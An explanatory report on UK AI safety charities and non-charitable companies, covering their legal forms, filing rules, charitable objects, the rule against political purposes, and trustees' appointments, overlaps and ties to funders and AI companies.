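# Trustees of UK-registered AI safety charities: what Charity Commission and Companies House filings show

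## Which AI safety bodies are registered charities, and what they must file

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. AI governance is the related work on the laws, institutions and company policies that shape AI's development. Several organisations in London and Oxford do research in these fields, train people to enter them, or fund others to do so. Some are registered charities and others are companies without charitable status in Britain. The careers service 80,000 Hours has set up one of each. An organisation's legal status largely determines how much the public can find out about who controls it and what it does with its money.

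Two public registers hold most of that information. The Charity Commission, a government department, registers and regulates charities in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators and registers, and OpenCharities, an independent website, republishes data from all three registers. Companies House registers companies across the United Kingdom and publishes each company's directors, accounts and articles (its constitution).

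### Trustees and legal forms

A charity's trustees are legally responsible for controlling it, but they need not run it from day to day. Effective Ventures Foundation is an Oxford charity that has housed many projects of the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Its trustees delegate daily operations to a director and to the head of each project, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), but the board remains legally responsible. No trustee was paid for the role in the year to June 2025.

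A company limited by guarantee has no shareholders; its members guarantee to pay a small sum if it fails. Many non-profit organisations choose this form, but it does not make them charities. A company that has only charitable purposes and joins the Commission's register becomes a charitable company. It then has a company number and a charity number, and files with both Companies House and the Commission. Its trustees are also its directors in company law.

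A company can register as a charity long after it incorporates. Safe AI London Ltd, which works as the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), incorporated on 19 June 2023. It joined the charity register almost nineteen months later, on 14 January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Safe AI London Ltd* entry.

A charitable incorporated organisation, or CIO, registers only with the Charity Commission and has no company number. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group once called the Effective Altruism Foundation, took this form in July 2021. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry lists it as a "foundation" CIO, in which the trustees are the only voting members.

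| Legal form | Files with the Charity Commission | Files with Companies House |
|---|---|---|
| CIO | Annual return, accounts, trustees' annual report | Nothing |
| Charitable company | Annual return, accounts, trustees' annual report | Accounts, confirmation statement |
| Ordinary company limited by guarantee | Nothing | Accounts, confirmation statement |

The annual return is a yearly form on a charity's income, spending, staff and other facts. The trustees' annual report accompanies the accounts and describes the charity's aims, work, governance and finances. A confirmation statement is a company's yearly declaration that its registered details are correct.

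### When the filings arrive, and what they contain

Charities have ten months from the end of their financial year to file their annual return and accounts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's financial year ends on 31 December, and the Charity Commission received its return and accounts for 2024 on 31 October 2025, the last day allowed. The filings for the two years before arrived on 30 and 31 October. In mid-October 2025, the latest accounts available were therefore for 2023, which had ended more than 21 months earlier.

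New charities have longer to file. According to a notice on the Charity Commission's entry for the 80,000 Hours Foundation, a recently registered charity need not update its information until ten months after its first financial period ends. Soon after Safe AI London registered, its entry had no accounts and no description of activities.

Companies have different filing deadlines. GovAI UK, the British arm of a research organisation on AI policy, was incorporated on 7 August 2024. Its Companies House entry, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, listed 7 May 2026 as the deadline for its first accounts, 21 months after incorporation. The other young companies discussed below also have 21 months to file their first accounts. Later accounts are due nine months after each year end, and the confirmation statement is due 14 days after the yearly date it refers to.

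After the October 2025 filing, the Center on Long-Term Risk's full charity entry showed three years of income, spending, assets and liabilities. It listed 17 employees and showed, in bands of £10,000, how many of them received more than £60,000. It also named the five trustees with their dates of appointment, listed the charity's internal policies and set out its charitable objects, the purposes its money and work must legally serve. Anyone can download the accounts from the same page.

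The accounts themselves give more detail. Effective Ventures' accounts run to 42 pages and include a list of the institutions that received its larger grants, a separate statement for each project's funds, and a note on payments to people connected with the trustees.

Parts of a charity's register entry can be out of date, because charities supply the text themselves. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* page shows figures for the year to June 2025 next to a description of the projects the charity "currently" runs. Its two examples are 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, both of which had left before that year ended. Where an entry and signed accounts differ on what a charity does, the accounts are the better evidence.

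### Which charities count

In this report, an AI safety charity is one whose objects or main reported work concern the safety or governance of advanced AI, or the building of that field. The Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence does not qualify because its work is public education about AI that does not focus on the technology's dangers or control. The Charity Commission's *Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* entry says the charity maintains AIhub.org, a free website that helps the general public understand AI.

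ICEED UK comes closer, because its Charity Commission entry includes education and research on the "safe and ethical application" of AI. But that item comes third, after two on sustainable development. Safety is a side interest for the charity, so this report excludes it too.

Seven registered charities pass.

| Charity | Charity number | Legal form | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures Foundation | 1149828 | Charitable company | 20 November 2012 |
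| Center on Long-Term Risk | 1195079 | CIO | 7 July 2021 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 1201294 | Charitable company | 12 December 2022 |
| Atlas Computing Initiative CIO | Not shown on its governing-document page | CIO | 15 January 2024 |
| Safe AI London Ltd (LISA) | 1211693 | Charitable company | 14 January 2025 |
| Arcadia Impact | 1212323 | CIO | 27 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours Foundation | 1212431 | Charitable company | 7 March 2025 |

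Four of the seven are easy to classify because their objects mention AI together with its risks or its safe development. They are the Center on Long-Term Risk, Safe AI London, Atlas Computing (Charity Commission, *Governing document Atlas Computing Initiative CIO*) and Arcadia Impact, which runs educational programmes and shared offices (Charity Commission, *Arcadia Impact*). The Cooperative AI Foundation, which the Charity Commission classes as a charitable company (*Governance Cooperative AI Foundation*), supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people.

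Effective Ventures is hard to classify because its charitable objects do not mention AI, and AI was never the larger part of its spending. In the year to June 2025 it spent £28.9 million on charitable activities, including about £1.8 million through its funds for GovAI and the research group Forethought, and another £5.1 million through its fund for 80,000 Hours. It belongs in this survey because it helped build the field, and its trustees were legally responsible for much of Britain's AI governance work. GovAI did its research and training inside Effective Ventures until November 2024. Forethought wrote its paper "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" there, and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, was also one of its projects.

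The 80,000 Hours Foundation counts as an AI safety charity only because of the service it supports, which announced in 2025 that it had sharpened its focus on careers that help make AI go well. The foundation's objects, as listed in the Charity Commission's *80,000 Hours Foundation* entry, cover careers, education and poverty and do not mention AI.

### The break-up of Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures worked as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that acts as the legal entity for projects that have none of their own. The sponsor receives the donations, employs the staff and is legally responsible for the projects. In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures decided to turn all its sponsored projects into independent organisations. They expect Effective Ventures itself to wind down in 2026 or later.

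| Project | Left Effective Ventures | UK legal form afterwards | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 | Charitable company | Charity 1207964 |
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 | Company limited by guarantee | Company 15883729 |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 | Company limited by guarantee | Company 16156175 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 | A non-charitable company and a charitable company | Charity 1212431 |

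Giving What We Can promotes giving in general, so it does not pass the test for the list of AI safety charities. It was formerly part of Effective Ventures, which received the funds of an older charity, the Giving What We Can Trust, in November 2017, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance Effective Ventures Foundation* page. The new British charity registered on 23 April 2024, four months before the split. Giving What We Can's later announcement gives 31 August as the date the split was completed. A page that Giving What We Can (2024) last updated on 19 August gave 25 August as the final day under Effective Ventures, but this was probably a planned date.

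80,000 Hours is split between a charity and a non-profit company that is not a charity. The company, 80,000 Hours Limited, runs the website, podcast, job board and individual advice. The charity, the 80,000 Hours Foundation, takes in donations and owns the intellectual property, as 80,000 Hours explained when the separation was complete. In an earlier post, 80,000 Hours said it was splitting because some of its work, such as advising someone who is thinking of joining a for-profit company, falls outside what the Charity Commission considers clearly charitable. Donations through a non-charity are much less tax-efficient, so the charity pays for only the clearly charitable part. The charity register shows the foundation's trustees and accounts, but the board that oversees the service belongs to the company.

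On 30 June 2025, three months after 80,000 Hours had left, Effective Ventures still held about £995,000 in funds restricted to 80,000 Hours and about £153,000 restricted to Forethought.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, had not finished leaving Effective Ventures when the trustees approved those accounts in January 2026. (Effective Ventures used to have the same name as the centre.) *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, by Caleb, Zach and Oscar, three of the staff involved, gave 1 July 2025 as the target date for combining the centre with EA Funds, a grant-making project, and taking both out of Effective Ventures as one organisation. The accounts record the merger as of that date but describe the wider separation as still under way. The centre's website presents it as an Effective Ventures project and gives Effective Ventures' charity number.

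### Bodies outside the charity register

The UK body of GovAI, probably the best-known British name in AI governance, is not a registered charity. GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes it as a company limited by guarantee and a subsidiary of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and was also once a project of Effective Ventures, has the same structure. Its *Organizational Structure* page names a US charity as the parent and a not-for-profit British company, number 14444004, as the subsidiary.

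This leaves the public with much less information. Effective Ventures' accounts for the year to June 2024, when GovAI was still inside the charity, show that GovAI's fund took in £2.5 million and spent £2.4 million. A British company that is not on the charity register does not have to file a trustees' annual report or an annual return with the Charity Commission, and the Commission publishes no breakdown of its income or staff pay. Its directors, articles and accounts are still public at Companies House, but company law has long let small companies leave income and spending out of their published accounts. GovAI UK's overview page there lists its business as "non-trading company" and does not mention AI research. Fuller accounts of the two groups have to come from their American parents.

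Several other organisations appear at Companies House as companies limited by guarantee:

- BlueDot Impact Ltd, number 14964572, incorporated on 27 June 2023, according to the Companies House's *BlueDot Impact Ltd* entry. BlueDot Impact's *Privacy Policy* (2026) calls it a UK non-profit and gives no charity number.
- Forethought Research, incorporated on 30 December 2024, two months before Forethought left Effective Ventures. At some point after 12 January 2026 the Companies House's *Forethought Research* entry carried a warning that its first confirmation statement was overdue.
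- PauseAI UK, the British branch of a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI. CorpSignals' *Pauseai Uk Ltd* profile gives its number as 15373608 and its incorporation date as 28 December 2023. It also notes that 3,202 companies share its registered address, so the address is no guide to where the group works.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, whose legal name is Alpenglow Group Limited. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited* profile gives the number 12308171 and an incorporation date of 11 November 2019.

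Searching the registers for these bodies requires their legal names, which often differ from their public ones. LISA files as Safe AI London Ltd and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as Alpenglow. ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives the campaign group's registered name as Secure Future Research Ltd.

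## Charitable objects and how they have been rewritten

A charity needs the Charity Commission's written consent to change its objects, while a company that is not a charity does not. Until the charity has that consent, it must keep using its money for the objects in its governing document.

### What the law requires

Under the Charities Act 2011, a charity may have only charitable purposes. A purpose is charitable if it fits one of thirteen descriptions in the Act and is for the public benefit. The descriptions include relieving poverty, advancing education, advancing health or saving lives, and advancing science. The last one covers purposes similar to the others. None mentions technology or its dangers, so a charity concerned with AI has to frame its work as education, public safety or another recognised charitable purpose. It must also show that its purposes benefit the public, because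 under the Act no kind of purpose is presumed to do so.

The government guidance *Charitable purposes* (2013) treats each description of charitable purposes as a broad heading covering many possible purposes, so each charity writes its own objects.

A change to a charitable company's objects has no legal effect under section 198 of the Act unless the Commission consents beforehand. The same rule covers changes to where the company's property goes on dissolution and changes that would let its directors or members benefit. When a company asks to change its objects, the Commission must consider the company's original purposes, how similar the new purposes are to the existing ones, and whether the new purposes suit current social and economic circumstances. The Charities Act 2022 introduced this test, according to the Charity Commission's *Charitable companies objects guidance*. If a company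 gives up charitable status, gifts it has already received and income it has already earned must still be used for the old objects.

Similar rules apply to CIOs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Constitution* (2021) can be amended by unanimous written agreement of the members or by 75% of the votes cast at a general meeting. New objects also need the Commission's prior consent, and no amendment takes effect until it appears on the register. The charity's trustees are its only members, so the Commission is the only outside check on a change of objects. In July 2026 the law firm Withers reported that the Commission had reissued its guidance with separate notes for companies and CIOs (*Charity Commission issues updated guidance on changing governing documents*, 2026).

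### The rule against political purposes

Many people who work on AI safety want governments to regulate the technology, and charity law limits how a charity can pursue that. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* defines a political purpose as one aimed at helping a political party, or at securing or opposing a change in law, policy or official decisions, in Britain or abroad. No charity can have such a purpose, because constitutionally neither the Commission nor the courts can decide whether a change in the law would benefit the public.

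A charity may still lobby for a new law if that would further its charitable purposes. It may even put all its resources into lobbying for a time, as in the Commission's example of a village preservation charity fighting a large development. But lobbying must not become its permanent and only activity, and a charity may never support a political party or candidate.

In its other examples, the Commission would refuse to register a group set up to oppose a new airport runway, but would accept an environmental charity that opposed the government's airports policy as part of wider work. The courts denied charitable status to a group that wanted to end all animal experiments, because only a change in the law could achieve that. They also thought a ban might harm the public by limiting medical research.

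By the same reasoning, the Commission would probably refuse to register a body whose only aim was a law to halt the development of the most powerful AI, but a public-safety charity could argue for the same law alongside research and teaching. The Commission suggests a company limited by guarantee for groups that want to pursue political purposes freely. PauseAI UK is one, although it may have chosen that form for other reasons.

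The rule applies to lobbying public bodies, including foreign governments, the European Union and the United Nations. Lobbying a private company does not count as political activity. A charity therefore has more freedom to urge an AI developer to test its models than to urge Parliament to require the tests, though either campaign must further its objects.

The Charity Commission's governance pages for Effective Ventures and the Cooperative AI Foundation list a policy on campaigns and political activity. The Center on Long-Term Risk's entry lists eleven policies, but not that one. Safe AI London had declared no policies when it was newly registered, according to the Commission's *Governance Safe AI London Ltd* page.

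### The five sets of objects

| Charity | Education | Public safety | Other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | The ethics of career choices | None | Charity effectiveness, poverty, and any other charitable purpose |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Emerging technologies, such as AI | None | Any other charitable purpose |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Education and research, particularly on AI and cooperation | Safe use, development and regulation of AI | None |
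| Atlas Computing | AI and its safe use | Research on safe AI, and free software tools | None |
| Safe AI London | AI safety | Safe development, use, governance and regulation of AI | None |

Effective Ventures may pursue any charitable purpose its trustees choose. The Charity Commission's *Governing document Effective Ventures Foundation* page lists three examples: making charities more effective by advising and educating the people who work with them, educating people about the ethics of career choices, and relieving poverty through research into its causes and remedies. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours fit these examples well, but GovAI's research on AI policy fits none of them, so it probably relied on the trustees' general power to choose charitable purposes.

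The Center on Long-Term Risk exists to advance education, "primarily" in emerging technologies. Its objects list research, grants, events and coaching as ways to improve public understanding of the benefits and risks of such technologies. The trustees may also advance any other charitable purpose, particularly by making grants, but the constitution bars them from spending the money on anything that is not charitable under Scottish or Northern Irish law. The list of activities skips from (b) to (d), perhaps because someone deleted an item during drafting.

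The other three charities have no general power of this kind. Each combines an education object with an undertaking to "promote the preservation and protection of the safety and health of the public". They registered about a year apart and probably didn't choose the same thirteen words independently. The later applicants may have copied wording that the Commission had already accepted, or all three may have used older model wording.

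The Cooperative AI Foundation and Safe AI London differ in how they may protect the public. The Cooperative AI Foundation can promote the safe "use, development and regulation" of AI, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document Cooperative AI Foundation* page. Safe AI London has a similar list that also includes governance, according to the Commission's *Governing document Safe AI London Ltd* page. In both documents, public safety is the purpose and regulation is a means to it, and neither names a law that the charity wants passed, which is consistent with the rule on political purposes.

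Atlas's objects on the Charity Commission's register allow it to protect the public by researching the safe development, use and control of AI, sharing the results and developing free software. They do not mention regulation, so Atlas would probably find it harder than the other two to justify a campaign for new legislation.

### When the governing documents changed

| Charity | Original document | Later changes | Registered as a charity |
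|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | 23 February 2012 | 9 October 2012, 25 August 2022, 10 February 2023 | 20 November 2012 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Constitution last amended 25 March 2021 | None shown | 7 July 2021 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 30 June 2021 | 17 November 2022 | 12 December 2022 |
| Atlas Computing | No earlier date shown | None shown | 15 January 2024 |
| Safe AI London | 19 June 2023 | New name 24 October 2023, new articles 25 July 2024, amendment filed 10 January 2025 | 14 January 2025 |

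All three charitable companies changed their articles shortly before they joined the charity register, probably to meet the Commission's requirements. Effective Ventures registered six weeks after filing the change, the Cooperative AI Foundation five days after, and Safe AI London four days after.

The evidence is clearest for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which was incorporated on 30 June 2021. Companies House's *Filing history for Cooperative AI Foundation* lists a statement of the company's objects on 28 November 2022, resolutions on 6 December and new articles on 7 December. According to the government guide *Make changes to your private limited company*, companies file that statement when they change the objects in their articles. The foundation therefore had different objects, or none, for more than sixteen months after incorporation. The charity register shows only the current text,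 so any earlier wording would be in the incorporation papers.

Safe AI London's history is harder to interpret. Endole, which republishes company data, lists resolutions filed on 24 August 2024 and further resolutions filed with amended articles on 10 January 2025. Endole shows no statement of objects with the January filing, so that amendment may have concerned other clauses. The present objects more likely date from the July 2024 articles.

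LISA's public descriptions of its mission also moved closer to the language of charity law. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, an early post by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, described a mission to improve the safety of advanced AI by "supporting and empowering individual researchers and small organisations". LISA's undated strategy overview, probably written later, gives the mission as advancing AI safety "for the public benefit by supporting education and research". These statements are not evidence of what the 2023 articles contained.

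The charity register does not show which clauses Effective Ventures changed in August 2022 and February 2023. Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* page lists no new articles or resolutions between May 2023 and February 2026, so the trustees seem to have decided on the break-up, and carried out most of it, without rewriting the constitution.

### Objects and stated work

The Center on Long-Term Risk has the widest gap between objects and stated aims. In the charity's *Annual report and financial statements* for 2023, the trustees describe its aim as research that reduces the worst risks of "astronomical suffering", or s-risks, which are possible futures containing suffering on an enormous scale. The trustees think such futures would most likely involve very powerful AI, so most of the research concerns how to stop AI systems from entering catastrophic conflicts. Neither the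 charity's objects nor its description of its activities on the charity register mentions suffering.

The charity's work still appears to fall within its objects. Catastrophic conflict between AI systems is a risk of an emerging technology. The introductory course for 24 participants and the summer fellowship for ten researchers fit the clauses on education and coaching. The charity's broader research on reducing suffering in the long-term future is less closely related to emerging technologies, but the word "primarily" and the trustees' general power allow for it.

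The charity's objects are to advance education and improve public understanding, but the trustees' summary of them mentions advancing research and not public understanding. The objects include publishing useful results to the general public. In 2023 the charity published papers and forum posts, but it shared some internal documents only with selected researchers and had not yet shared other work at all. This does not show a breach, since the charity planned to publish some of that work later. But someone who had read only the objects would probably expect the charity to deal more with the public.

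Safe AI London's objects do not mention office space, its most visible service. Fox and colleagues offered researchers desks, meeting rooms, catering and help with immigration, and said that LISA charged long-term residents to cover its costs. The objects do allow the charity to support research, which an office can do, and the Charity Commission's entry classifies the charity as a provider of buildings or facilities.

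The Cooperative AI Foundation's objects are broader than its stated work. The description reproduced on OpenCharities covers grants and events to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. The objects also allow the foundation to promote regulation, which the description omits.

### The case for and against broad objects

Broad objects let trustees respond to new problems without asking for permission. If Effective Ventures had been limited to its three named purposes, it would probably have needed the Commission's consent to new objects before it could house GovAI, Forethought and BlueDot Impact. The Center on Long-Term Risk could likewise fund work unrelated to technology if its trustees decided the worst risks lay elsewhere. Safe AI London does not have this freedom, but this matters little as long as it works on AI safety.

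The drawback of broad objects is that donors and the regulator learn very little from them. A donor who read Effective Ventures' objects would not learn that it paid for research on AI policy. The Charity Commission would struggle to argue that any charitable project fell outside those objects, but it does accept such wording. Its *Governing document QP Foundation* page shows a charity, registered in February 2024, whose only object is to further whatever charitable purposes its trustees see fit.

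Donors to a charity with broad objects can still protect a gift by restricting it to one project, as donors to 80,000 Hours did. Narrower objects don't always give donors much more information, since Safe AI London's don't mention its offices, but they do restrict the trustees. Atlas would need the Commission's consent to new objects before it could spend money on poverty research, while Effective Ventures could move unrestricted money between poverty and AI without asking.

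## Trustees and directors, and the people who recur across boards

Effective Ventures had three trustees in August 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk and Safe AI London each had six when last recorded, and the Cooperative AI Foundation had five. People who joined after 2022 held fifteen of those twenty seats.

### The boards as last recorded

The Charity Commission's register gives trustees' names and usually their appointment dates, but not their occupations. Occupations come mostly from the organisations' own websites. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists the charity's trustees without describing them.

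| Charity and date of record | Trustee | Joined the board | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, August 2026 | Lincoln Quirk | 23 May 2023 | Founder of the money-transfer company Sendwave |
| | Eli Rose | 9 February 2024 | Program officer at the funder Coefficient Giving |
| | Patrick Gruban | 20 March 2024 | Co-director of EA Germany; runs a textile company |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, November 2026 | Max Daniel | 13 September 2021 | Not given |
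| | Tobias Baumann | 1 December 2021 | Not given |
| | Linh Chi Nguyen | 18 January 2022 | Not given |
| | Stefan Torges | 2 or 3 July 2023 | Former director of operations at the charity |
| | Jesse Clifton | Between April and November 2026 | Grantmaking officer at the funder Macroscopic Ventures |
| | Mia Taylor | Between April and November 2026 | Former interim research director of the charity |
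| Cooperative AI Foundation, May 2026 | Gillian Hadfield (chair) | 30 June 2021 | Professor at Johns Hopkins University |
| | Allan Dafoe | 30 June 2021 | Google DeepMind |
| | Audrey Tang | 15 May 2025 | Taiwan's cyber ambassador |
| | Jesse Clifton | 6 June 2025 | As above |
| | Thore Graepel | 2 October 2025 | Google DeepMind and University College London |
| Safe AI London, June 2026 | Charles Ciumei (chair) | Not given | King's Counsel (senior barrister) |
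| | Ryan Kidd | Not given | Co-leader of MATS, a research training programme |
| | Adam Gleave | Not given | Co-founder of FAR.AI, a research organisation |
| | David Norman | Not given | Not confirmed |
| | Andrew Sutton | Not given | Not confirmed |
| | Connor Campbell | 19 March or 23 April 2026 | Not given |

Atlas Computing, Arcadia Impact and the 80,000 Hours Foundation each have a page of trustees on the Charity Commission's register. Atlas and Arcadia are charitable incorporated organisations, so Companies House holds no record of their boards.

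### Effective Ventures since 2022

Effective Ventures replaced its entire board between 2022 and March 2025. Its trustees in 2022 were Nick Beckstead, Tasha McCauley, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Claire Zabel and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. In March 2025, the Charity Commission's *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation* page listed only Quirk, Rose and Gruban.

Quirk is the only current trustee who was on the board when it decided on the break-up in November 2023. Rose and Gruban joined a few months later and have overseen most of it. Effective Ventures says its chief executive, Rob Gledhill, used to be head of groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its projects.

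The board has stayed at three since then. OpenCharities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* page showed the same names and dates in May 2026. This is a small board for a charity that had 68 employees and spent £37.5 million in the year to June 2025, although its work is shrinking as projects leave.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's turnover

The Cooperative AI Foundation began 2025 with five trustees: Dafoe (chair), Hadfield, Dario Amodei, Ruairi Donnelly and Eric Horvitz. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* lists recruiting new trustees among the tasks left unfinished that year.

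Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 1 March 2025. Hadfield took over as chair on 15 May, the day Tang joined, and Dafoe stayed on as an ordinary trustee. On 6 June Donnelly resigned and Clifton joined, which looks like an arranged handover. Graepel joined on 2 October, four weeks before Norman and Hammond (2025) announced the appointment in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*.

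Horvitz's departure is harder to date. The 2024 accounts list Horvitz as a trustee and give no resignation date. In May 2026, OpenCharities' copy of the register no longer listed Horvitz, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's website still named Horvitz as one of six trustees. The register copy is probably right, because the web page still called the foundation "new" and contained Latin placeholder text, although someone had updated it to add Graepel.

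Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, announced that Brigit Goebelbecker would become the foundation's chief executive in October 2026. Goebelbecker came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Hadfield was still chair at the time of the announcement in September.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk and Safe AI London

Donnelly was the Center on Long-Term Risk's first chair, serving from the charity's registration on 7 July 2021 until 3 July 2023. Torges joined as Donnelly left, on 2 July according to the charity's accounts and 3 July according to the register. The board then stayed the same for almost three years, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees Center on Long-Term Risk* page. In April 2026 the page listed Daniel, Baumann, Nguyen, Torges and Jonas Vollmer, none of them as chair. By November, Vollmer, who co-founded the research group in 2013,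 had become an adviser, and Clifton and Taylor had joined.

Clifton's return is surprising because he had stopped running the charity over a disagreement about its purpose. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) wrote that he had come to think nobody can tell whether work to prevent s-risks would reduce suffering or add to it. The board disagreed. He said he would keep contributing to the field, and about a year later he was a trustee.

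Safe AI London's board has changed less. The Charity Commission's entry for September 2025 listed five trustees, all of whom were still on the board the following June. The only newcomer is Campbell, and sources differ on when he joined. The Charity Commission's *Trustees Safe AI London Ltd* page gave 19 March 2026, as did OpenCharities' copy on 3 May. By June, OpenCharities gave 23 April. The charity may have corrected the date. Safe AI London is a company, so the notice of Campbell's appointment at Companies House should show which date is right.

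### Matching people across records

The records often name the same person in different ways. Audrey Tang, whose Chinese given name is Feng, appears as "A Tang" in the Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts and as "Feng Tang" on the register. Both give the appointment date as 15 May 2025, the day after *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) announced it. Similarly, the accounts list "J Clifton" and the register lists "Jesse Thomas Scott Clifton", both with an appointment date of 6 June 2025.

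A shared name is weak evidence without a matching date or biography. Safe AI London has a trustee called David Charles Norman, and a David Norman was managing director of the Cooperative AI Foundation. They may well be the same person, since both organisations work in the same small field, but neither the register nor the foundation's announcements confirm this. The foundation's accounts list Norman as a senior manager, not a trustee, so the title "managing director" does not mean that Norman was a director in company law.

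Andrew Keith Sutton, another Safe AI London trustee, presents the same problem. GovAI's *Team* page lists an affiliate named Andrew Sutton, who works on AI and the financial system at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The page does not mention Safe AI London.

Companies House is the best place to check a match, because it shows each director's month and year of birth and other company appointments. It also keeps the names of former directors, with the dates they left. The charity register's public list shows only current trustees, so the names of a CIO's former trustees have to come from old accounts or saved copies of the register. For example, Donnelly's time at the Center on Long-Term Risk appears in its accounts for 2023 but not in its current register entry.

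The Charity Commission's trustee pages have a column headed "other trusteeships". On the *Trustees SafeLives* page, for example, which is for a charity unconnected with AI, one trustee's row names the Belarus Free Theatre and another's reads "None on record". The column covers only charities, so it would not show a seat on the board of GovAI or a job at an AI company.

Funders change their names too. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The Cooperative AI Foundation's launch page credits its first $15 million commitment to the Center for Emerging Risk Research, while its later website credits the same sum to Macroscopic, so a search under one name would miss part of the funder's history.

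### Where the boards overlap

| Person | Connection | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly | Chaired the Center on Long-Term Risk until July 2023; trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation until June 2025 | Shared seat |
| Jesse Clifton | Trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk | Shared seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Trustee of Effective Ventures in 2022; director of GovAI in November 2026 | Shared seat, at different dates |
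| Jesse Clifton | Executive director, later trustee, of the Center on Long-Term Risk | Staff to board |
| Stefan Torges | Director of operations, then trustee, of the Center on Long-Term Risk | Staff to board |
| Mia Taylor | Interim research director, later trustee, of the Center on Long-Term Risk | Staff to board |
| Ryan Kidd | Member of LISA's founding team, later its trustee | Staff to board |
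| Allan Dafoe | Affiliate and former director of GovAI; trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation | Post at one body, seat at another |

Clifton links the most organisations. He joined the Cooperative AI Foundation in June 2025, having recently led the Center on Long-Term Risk, and now sits on both boards. He also works for Macroscopic, which funds both charities. Donnelly's two seats probably overlapped between 2021 and 2023, but the foundation's 2024 accounts do not show when Donnelly joined.

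GovAI is not on the charity register, so it has directors rather than trustees. In November 2026 they were McCauley, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and Helen Toner, interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. McCauley and Toner served together on OpenAI's board until November 2023. GovAI was still part of Effective Ventures in 2022, so McCauley was legally responsible for its work then as well.

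Dafoe founded GovAI but is not among its present directors. While it was still part of Effective Ventures, GovAI published a plan for its advisory board, which Dafoe chaired, to become its board of trustees once it was independent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website still listed Dafoe as GovAI's president in May 2026, but GovAI's own page lists Dafoe only as an affiliate.

The overlaps extend to staff. Lewis Hammond, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research director, is a GovAI affiliate and was a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021.

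### Trustees who work for AI companies and funders

| Trustee | Board | Employer or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Cooperative AI Foundation, until March 2025 | Anthropic |
| Allan Dafoe | Cooperative AI Foundation | Google DeepMind |
| Thore Graepel | Cooperative AI Foundation | Google DeepMind |
| Eric Horvitz | Cooperative AI Foundation, no longer listed by May 2026 | Microsoft |
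| Jesse Clifton | Cooperative AI Foundation and Center on Long-Term Risk | Macroscopic Ventures |
| Jonas Vollmer | Center on Long-Term Risk, until 2026 | Macroscopic Ventures (co-founder) |
| Eli Rose | Effective Ventures | Coefficient Giving |
| Claire Zabel | Effective Ventures, in 2022 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving |
| Nick Beckstead | Effective Ventures, in 2022 | FTX Future Fund |

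The Cooperative AI Foundation was the only one of these charities with trustees from AI companies. In May 2026, two of its five trustees worked for Google DeepMind, and its website also listed advisers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The funders' staff are spread more widely. Rose works on building up the field of catastrophic-risk research at Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until recently. Under that name it had provided most of GovAI's money, according to GovAI's earlier page. So when Rose joined Effective Ventures' board, GovAI, one of the projects it housed, depended heavily on Rose's employer. Beckstead ran the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The Charity Commission later examined conflicts of interest at Effective Ventures.

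The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving as funders. The charity's 2023 accounts record that it had also advised Macroscopic on grants. Vollmer's biography on the charity's website mentions co-leading Macroscopic but gives no dates, so it is unclear whether Vollmer held that job while a trustee.

EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page lists Anthropic's first two major funding rounds among Macroscopic's past investments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's main backer had thus invested in the company that one of the foundation's trustees ran. This is relevant to assessing the board's independence, though it does not show that the investment influenced any of the foundation's decisions.

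### Expertise and independence

The Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees need some technical knowledge because they decide on every grant above £50,000. In its 2024 funding round, the foundation received just over 350 applications and made three grants, averaging £219,000. Graepel co-wrote two of the papers that launched the field and can judge such proposals better than most people. Outside experts and volunteer reviewers also advise the foundation, so its trustees do not have to supply all the expertise themselves.

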